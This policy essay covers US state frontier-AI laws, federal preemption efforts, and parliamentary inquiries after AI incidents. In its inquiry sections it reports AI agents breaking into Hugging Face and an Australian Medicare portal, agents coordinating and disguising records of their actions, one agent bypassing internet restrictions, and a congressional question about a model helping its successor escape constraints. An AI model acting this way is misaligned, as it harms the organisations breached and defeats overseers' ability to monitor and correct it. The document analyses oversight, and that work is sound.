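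## What legislatures have passed, blocked and weakened

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the American rules that developers must follow come from the states. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier developers. The legislatures in California and New York first passed much stronger versions than the ones that became binding.

### Two California bills, a year apart

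State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes stricter duties than any of the three states has since enacted. Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that couldn't certify this would have had to add safeguards, and could not have started training while an unreasonable risk remained. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have ordered the company to delete the model.

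The California Legislature softened *SB 1047* (2024) before passing it in August. The text sent to the governor no longer banned risky training runs, and it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, along with some expensively modified versions. It still required developers to write a safety plan before training and to be able to shut the model down completely. It barred them from releasing the model, or using it internally, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

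Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. The Assembly had passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the act. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the Assembly's 48 votes were six short.

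Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's replacement bill. It still singles out models by the computing power used to train them, so Newsom's stated objection doesn't fully explain why he signed this bill and rejected the earlier one. The bills differ more in what they require developers to do.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses what to promise on each subject, and can later weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

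SB 53 also has smaller penalties than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those fines could have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. It also omits a provision in SB 1047 that would have let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation.

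Because SB 53 measures companies by revenue, it places few duties on a start-up that has spent billions on a model but has nothing to sell. The start-up only has to issue a basic report when it releases a model and report serious incidents, and the law sets fines only for large developers. SB 1047 would have applied all of its duties to such a company.

The definition of an incident also became narrower. SB 1047 counted a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, losing control of a model generally counts only if somebody is hurt. SB 1047 also required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year, whereas SB 53 only has officials recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

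These concessions won over few legislators. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same split as on SB 1047. But the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53.

### New York's law before and after its amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill required outside audits, but an amendment removed that requirement before the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused in certain ways. "Deploy" included most use by the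 developer itself, so the ban could have applied to unreleased models used by its staff. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators finished the changes on 11 March 2026 and she signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

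It is reasonable to complain that a ban on "unreasonable risk" is too vague, since there is no agreed test for it. Legislators could have defined the term or told an agency to define it, but they removed the ban instead. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces most of the original with duties close to California's. It cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and narrows "deploy" to mean only making a model available to others. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but applies it to California's narrower list of incidents.

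Some of the changes made the law stronger. The number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe fell from 100 to just over 50. The changes also removed language that would have excused a developer for harm done by someone else unless that harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, can add reporting duties without a new law.

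From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with that office. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the law doesn't let the office reject a developer because its model is unsafe. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

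### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois adopted the outside audit requirement that New York had dropped. The state's House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026, according to Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as going significantly further than the laws in California and New York. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

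The auditor must report whether the developer complied with the part of the law that covers frameworks, and must make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). This should make it harder for a developer to hide a broken promise. But developers still write their own frameworks, so one that promised little could do well in an audit.

The Illinois law takes effect slowly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that whistleblower protection and the duty to file with the state begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028. The later date is nearly 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 20-fold in that period.

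California's SB 813 deals with who should do this kind of checking. The state Senate passed an early version by 31 to 7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026). An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that this version would have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September drops the commission and gives an existing agency until January 2028 to decide how assessors can qualify as "independent verification organizations".

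The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any requirement that developers hire one of these organisations. A company might still want an audit because a court can consider it in a lawsuit, though it doesn't settle the case. The company can pay its own assessor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

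The final version of SB 813 passed the Senate 37 to 0. The opponents may have changed their minds because the bill required less of companies, but the summer's break-ins by AI agents could also have persuaded them.

| Bill | Who owes the main duties | Main duties | Largest fine | Degree of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California, vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Third, and the second through court orders |
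| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow own framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Third, mostly over disclosure |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models | Safety plan; no deployment at unreasonable risk; report incidents within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Third, and the second through court orders |
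| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow own framework; file a statement; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Third, mostly over disclosure |
| SB 315, Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Third, over disclosure with an outside check |
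| SB 813, California, signed September 2026 | No developer | The state decides who qualifies as an expert assessor | None | None by itself |

### Washington against the state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. On 11 December President Trump pursued much the same aim without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

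Two more federal steps followed, according to Broadband Breakfast. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a published framework. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. Under the statement, the FTC would treat a state law like Colorado's as overridden wherever the law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

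The Senate's vote against overriding state laws did not bind the president. Senators passed nothing to protect those laws from the executive, which would have required a new statute that Trump could have vetoed. Rejecting a proposal blocks only the methods that need the legislature's consent, and the executive can sue a state without a new vote in Congress.

The 99 votes to remove the moratorium also exaggerate how firmly senators opposed it. Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail. Fox and Jordan's work on deniability suggests another difficulty for voters, which is that senators can point to their own popular vote in favour of state laws and leave the president to attack those laws.

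Still, the vote had a large practical effect, because the moratorium could have blocked state frontier laws for a decade. An executive order can only threaten them, and several states ignored the threat. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring.

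Colorado did weaken its AI law. The 2024 AI Act covered systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and was due to take effect at the end of June 2026. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker replacement mentioned earlier, which relies mainly on notice. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they can't fully explain it, because Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law and legislators had already postponed it.

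Utah's frontier bill is a clearer case of federal pressure, because it failed after the White House opposed it. Keith reports that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session. Federal opposition seems to have worked best where a bill had not yet become law or where the state's governor had doubts.

### The industry's case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues that a single national standard would be better than 50 different sets of rules. Its head, Matt Schruers, said at the Washington panel that Keith covered that some states require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. He added that states may define AI products differently. Schruers expects small companies to suffer most, because they can least afford to comply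 with many different rules and may have to leave some states.

He has a point about age checks, but the argument is weaker for frontier models. The main duties in all three states apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they don't burden small firms. The laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine says they have already created a de facto national standard. They still differ in details such as the deadline for reporting an incident, but a developer can usually satisfy every state by following the strictest rule. California and New York also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves one.

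A national law would therefore save frontier developers some paperwork. Its larger effect could be to stop states from adding stronger duties, which would happen if Congress set a maximum standard rather than a minimum. Representative Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would set a minimum, so stronger state laws would remain in force. Fiefia accepts part of Schruers's argument. He thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he wants states to keep control of subjects such as fraud and children's safety.

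CCIA also makes an economic case for overriding state AI laws, which its chief economist estimated in November 2025 would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. If the laws hardly slow adoption, over nine-tenths of the estimated saving disappears.

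The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These figures are a poor measure of how much states regulate frontier developers, because SB 53 was then the only state law on frontier safety. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first in the nation, and New York had not yet signed its own.

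### What lobbying can explain

Finding out who lobbied is easier than measuring what the lobbying achieved. The trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations opposed SB 1047, although the Senate committee's analysis also lists many technology companies as supporters. Between March and August 2024 the bill lost its ban on risky training, which would have pleased its opponents. But legislators also had a good reason of their own to drop the ban, because judging how dangerous a model will be before it exists is difficult.

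Industry pressure sometimes failed completely. CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

Companies and their trade groups don't always agree on legislation. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 315 while industry trade groups opposed it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. It may have become more worried about the risks, but SB 315 also requires much less of a company that already publishes a safety framework, and supporting a mild law can help prevent a strict one.

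Advocacy groups also lobbied. Economic Security California Action and Encode co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, according to the Senate committee's analysis of SB 1047 and the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53* (2025). In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill and often helps write it. To separate each side's influence, researchers could compare the letters from companies and advocates with the amendments that followed.

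### Britain's missing bill

By December 2026 the British government had not introduced a bill to regulate frontier AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim more cautiously. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

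Labour has a large majority in the House of Commons, so it can't blame the opposition or a veto for the lack of a frontier AI law. Ministers also control most of the Commons timetable, so MPs who want such a law can rarely pass one without them. California's legislators sent SB 1047 to a governor who disliked it, and he had to reject it publicly and give his reasons. British ministers have avoided that by not introducing a bill. MPs also have no recorded vote on frontier AI that a challenger could use against them, and Arnold's argument about opinions that an opponent could arouse depends heavily on such votes.

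### New conditions or existing practice

Supporters of the state laws see them as proof that elected bodies can act before a disaster. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The dates support her view, since California's law was in force and New York's had been enacted before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

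The laws themselves support a less flattering account, in which legislatures required what large developers were already doing. SB 53 states that major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". New York's legislators put almost the same sentence in their amended law, and the list of framework subjects in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* closely follows California's. Wiener presented SB 1047 as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. He may have described it that way to reassure colleagues, since a legal ban on risky releases would have gone well beyond a voluntary commitment.

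Writing existing practice into law makes it enforceable. A company could quietly ignore a framework it had published voluntarily, but California can now fine it for ignoring the framework or misleading the public about it. The law also covers developers that had published little, which legislators gave as their reason for passing it.

Elected bodies have thus exercised the third degree of control over disclosure, setting binding conditions in advance, but they have mostly let developers decide how safe a model must be. Neither California's nor New York's law lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. Illinois has gone furthest beyond existing practice by requiring audits, but nobody will know how thorough these are until 2028.

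Majorities in the California and New York legislatures were ambitious enough to vote for bans on releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, and voters had little hold over him because he was in his last permitted term. Governor Hochul signed New York's ban into law, but only after legislators had agreed to amend the act, and the amendments repealed the ban.

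The bills also do not show that legislators acted out of fear of voters. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and, after the governor vetoed it, wrote a weaker bill that the governor would sign. A legislator who mainly wanted to avoid blame could have stopped after the veto, since he had already cast a popular vote. His persistence fits selection, in which voters elect someone who already cares about the issue, better than sanction, in which a legislator acts for fear of being voted out.

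## Parliamentary inquiries after AI incidents

Legislators who have set no conditions on AI developers can still question them after something goes wrong. Members of the Australian Parliament, the US Congress and the New York City Council did this in the second half of 2026, mostly because AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to supervise federal agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and organised groups the means to complain, and respond when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer alarms, because a patrol takes time and mostly finds conduct that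 bothers nobody, whereas a complaint comes from voters who will be grateful for help.

Fire-alarm oversight depends on someone outside the agency or company who notices the harm, can tell who caused it and is free to complain. People who live beside a data centre can do all three. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may not notice it, and the people most likely to know about it work for the developer. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

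Employees can raise the alarm too, but they may lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The company did not identify what they had shared, so outsiders can't judge whether they were exposing a danger. The dismissals may still discourage their colleagues from contacting anyone outside the company.

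### The Medicare breach in Australia

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It opened non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The dates below come mainly from ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government e-mails and text messages.

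| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 9 |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee | 17 |
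| 23 November | A minister gives parliament almost 100 pages of documents | 48 |

The government heard about the breach 83 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. OpenAI answered to parliament 109 days after the breach. Nobody in Australia had raised an alarm. Hugging Face's alarm about a separate attack led indirectly to the discovery. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training incidents after that attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

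Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise to the committee. ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it would now notify victims even when it had only partial information. He also said OpenAI was using a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear.

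The committee received an apology, an explanation and some figures that it could not easily check. No penalty had followed by late November. The government had set up a taskforce and a review, was considering whether the breach violated Australian law, and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. It was also considering compulsory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

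OpenAI's behaviour does seem to have changed. The company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It did so in the week before the hearing, so Kwon's questioning can't have caused the change. The prospect of testifying may have prompted it, or the anger that followed when the prime minister made the Medicare breach public less than two weeks before the hearing.

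The November documents, which the government released after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, showed that officials had been slow as well. OpenAI had written to an address for public tip-offs, and nobody at Services Australia saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency's security chief later told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Ministers, like companies, may prefer to choose when bad news comes out. A duty to report incidents only to the executive would leave parliament dependent on ministers to disclose them.

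### Congress and the attack on Hugging Face

American legislators wrote to OpenAI sooner but had less success. By 10 August, House Democrats had sent the company 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). As the minority party, they could not compel anyone to testify. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that a total of 51 had signed letters to the two companies calling for hearings. OpenAI missed a 24 August deadline for its internal incident logs and supplied only some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

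OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spend six days examining what its agents had done. Their report of 26 August gave legislators most of what they knew about the attack. It found that hundreds of agents had worked together and that some had disguised records of their actions. But the researchers focused on one week in July and did not establish when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) explains. Representative Greg Casar objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators and supervised their access.

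Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 9 September. In a letter, he accused OpenAI of letting its tests continue after it knew the agents were misbehaving. The METR report had not settled whether this was true. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he set 16 detailed questions and demanded records of the company's policies and its handling of such behaviour, all by 1 October. Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal also demanded answers from OpenAI's Sam Altman on 9 September, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman said the company had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave Hawley the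 records.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his own deadline. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often work too fast for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. He asked for more public reporting of incidents, and several senators agreed. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

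Executive bodies used stronger legal tools. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies in mid-October. These demands may uncover more than Hawley's letter did, but prosecutors and regulators will receive the documents and don't have to share them with legislators.

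### Who stopped the work

OpenAI paused some of its work twice while Congress was asking questions. Axios reported the first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI gave the restart date in *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported the second pause in September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What legislators did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 10 August | | House Democrats sent 23 questions |
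| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run | |
| 31 August | Gave House members some of the logs they had requested | |
| 9 September | | Hawley opened his inquiry |
| By 25 September | Paused further training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | |
| 30 September | | Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing |

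The first pause came 22 days before Hawley's inquiry and 43 days before his hearing, but after the letter from House Democrats, whose questions may have added to the pressure. OpenAI restarted its largest run three days before it handed over even part of the logs, which suggests it did not feel obliged to satisfy Congress first. The second pause followed another incident on 20 September, when an agent got past a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

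The second degree of control is stopping work under way, and in these cases only the company did so. In late October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They had to ask because Congress had given no official the power to require it.

### The New York City Council

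New York's city council has far less authority over AI than Congress, but on 5 October it publicly questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Meta had agreed early to attend. The other three accepted after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*. House Democrats could not make that threat in August. The council also subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had ignored its invitations, but nobody from the company came, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. A subpoena has little effect on a company determined to ignore it until someone enforces it, usually by going to court.

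Menin asked each company to estimate the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that the number should not matter because a 1%, 10% or 20% chance would be equally unacceptable, an answer Menin called "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The exchange made news, but the council learned nothing from it about any particular model.

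The former employees who testified were more useful as people who could alert legislators to problems. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, described companies that "move fast, break things, fix them later". One bill before the council would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines. Insiders would be rewarded only if the company had broken a law that carries a fine.

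### The Nvidia hearings

Congress showed in December that it can get the head of a major technology company to testify within weeks. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and American export controls bar it from selling the most advanced ones to China. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. China has denied the claims about Alice Huang.

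The Republican chairs of three House committees gave Jensen Huang until the evening of 13 November to accept an interview "or a subpoena will be issued", according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). Huang appeared behind closed doors on 1 December, 33 days after the Times's report, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, followed the next day. Lawmakers said Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Questioning two people separately about the same events let the committees check the company's account, which a single prepared statement would not have allowed.

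The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in public on 3 December, at a hearing on export controls (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them (The Korea Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025 after some of its employees resisted an inspection.

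The senators who questioned Huang had two advantages over those who questioned OpenAI. The chairs belonged to the majority, so their subpoena threats were credible, and they could ask whether Huang's company had complied with an existing law. Huang's denial matters because selling restricted chips could be illegal, but OpenAI can admit to restarting a training run too early without admitting to an offence.

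### Subpoenas promised and subpoenas issued

Democrats gain control of the committees and their subpoena power on 3 January 2027. Senator Ed Markey wrote on election night that someone would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, as Lau and colleagues report. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

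None of these promises is yet an official act. The Senate Banking Committee has gone furthest, voting on 3 December to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. Some members also said they would subpoena Nvidia's directors but had not voted to do so, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. The outgoing Republican chair, Tim Scott, said the change of party control need not prevent it.

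The promises also concern the safety of frontier models less often than one might expect. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what lawmakers have said they will investigate. Its entries from 24 November to 1 December are about Nvidia, companies that supply surveillance tools to the government, and Google's dealings with schools. Other Democrats want to examine how AI companies disclose incidents, but a chair has limited staff and hearing time and may prefer the Nvidia affair, which offers a famous witness and a connection to President Trump.

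### Whether hearings change behaviour

Research on agencies and ministers gives some evidence that hearings work. Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) found that problems in federal agencies were less likely to recur if Congress had held an oversight hearing on them. Committees may choose problems that are easier to fix, which would exaggerate the effect. In Britain, Meghan Benton and Meg Russell's *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013) traced recommendations from seven House of Commons committees and found that the government accepted about 40% of them. It also concluded that committees influence officials who expect to be questioned later, which a count of recommendations misses.

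Companies have less reason than federal agencies to respond to hearings, because Congress doesn't set their budgets. The threat of bad publicity or new laws also weakens if legislators lose interest. Nvidia announced stricter checks before Huang testified, including a requirement that some overseas customers verify where its chips are. But the company had also lost about $1 trillion in market value and faced possible enforcement of the export rules, so the hearings were only one of its reasons to act.

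### Preparing laws or replacing them

An inquiry can prepare the way for a law by establishing facts and making powerful people defend themselves in public. The best American precedent involves the same Senate committee that questioned Huang. In 1933 its lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, used subpoenaed records to question leading bankers about their conduct before the stock market crash. In 1933 and 1934 Congress passed major laws on the sale and trading of securities. The Depression and a Democratic landslide had already made such laws likely, but the hearings gave legislators specific abuses to prohibit.

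Hawley and the Australian government may be taking the same approach. Hawley used his hearing to argue for a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents that cause harm. He had described the bill in a newspaper article the day before, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, so the hearing publicised his proposal but did not shape it. The Australian inquiry influenced the debate more clearly, because it exposed a 29-day silence that a reporting duty could prevent.

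Critics reply that a hearing lets legislators look tough without passing anything. Mother Jones called Hawley's inquiry "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the AI industry and noted that most AI bills had not even reached a vote in committee. The official in the earlier worked example can safely criticise an unpopular executive on television, but perhaps cannot safely vote for a rule that wealthy donors oppose. Congress also has a record of not following through. In 2024, a Senate working group recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little about it.

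In Washington, the evidence so far favours the critics, since nearly five months of letters and hearings after the Hugging Face attack had produced no binding federal rule on AI agents. Republicans controlled Congress throughout that period and the president opposed regulation, so the Democrats could blame others. From January, Democratic chairs will decide which executives to question and which bills get a committee vote. The president could still veto a bill, but Democrats could not blame a veto if their committees failed to vote.

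## Legislative powers that act before harm occurs

Some of the bills those committees could vote on would let the government act before an AI system harms anyone. Congress once held that kind of power over atomic energy and created a special committee to use it.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons and materials under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to supervise the Commission. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members could question plans for a reactor or a weapon before anyone built it. The committee had its own expert staff and could issue subpoenas. It could send bills to both chambers, a power that joint committees normally lack. From 1954 the Commission had to show the committee certain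 decisions, such as agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries, at least 30 days before they took effect.

In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to be probably the most powerful committee Congress had ever had. It exercised the fourth degree of control, influencing the direction of nuclear technology. One chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, and other members pushed for nuclear submarines and civilian reactors.

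The duty to inform the committee did not always work. In 1956 the Commission's safety advisers warned that they knew too little to be sure that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Commission offered the committee the advisers' report only in confidence and approved construction. Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, objected, and the next year Congress required the advisers to publish their reports. The reactor's owners still built it, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

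The Price-Anderson Act, which opened up the safety reports, also helps explain why critics accused the committee of promoting the industry. It capped the damages payable after a reactor accident at $560 million, of which taxpayers would cover $500 million. Several of the committee's leading members represented states with nuclear laboratories or factories and wanted the technology to succeed. Other committees had little say over nuclear matters, so people worried about safety had almost nowhere else in Congress to go. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, 1993) describes how this closed arrangement broke down once other committees began to hold hearings on reactors. Congress split the Commission in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion, and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

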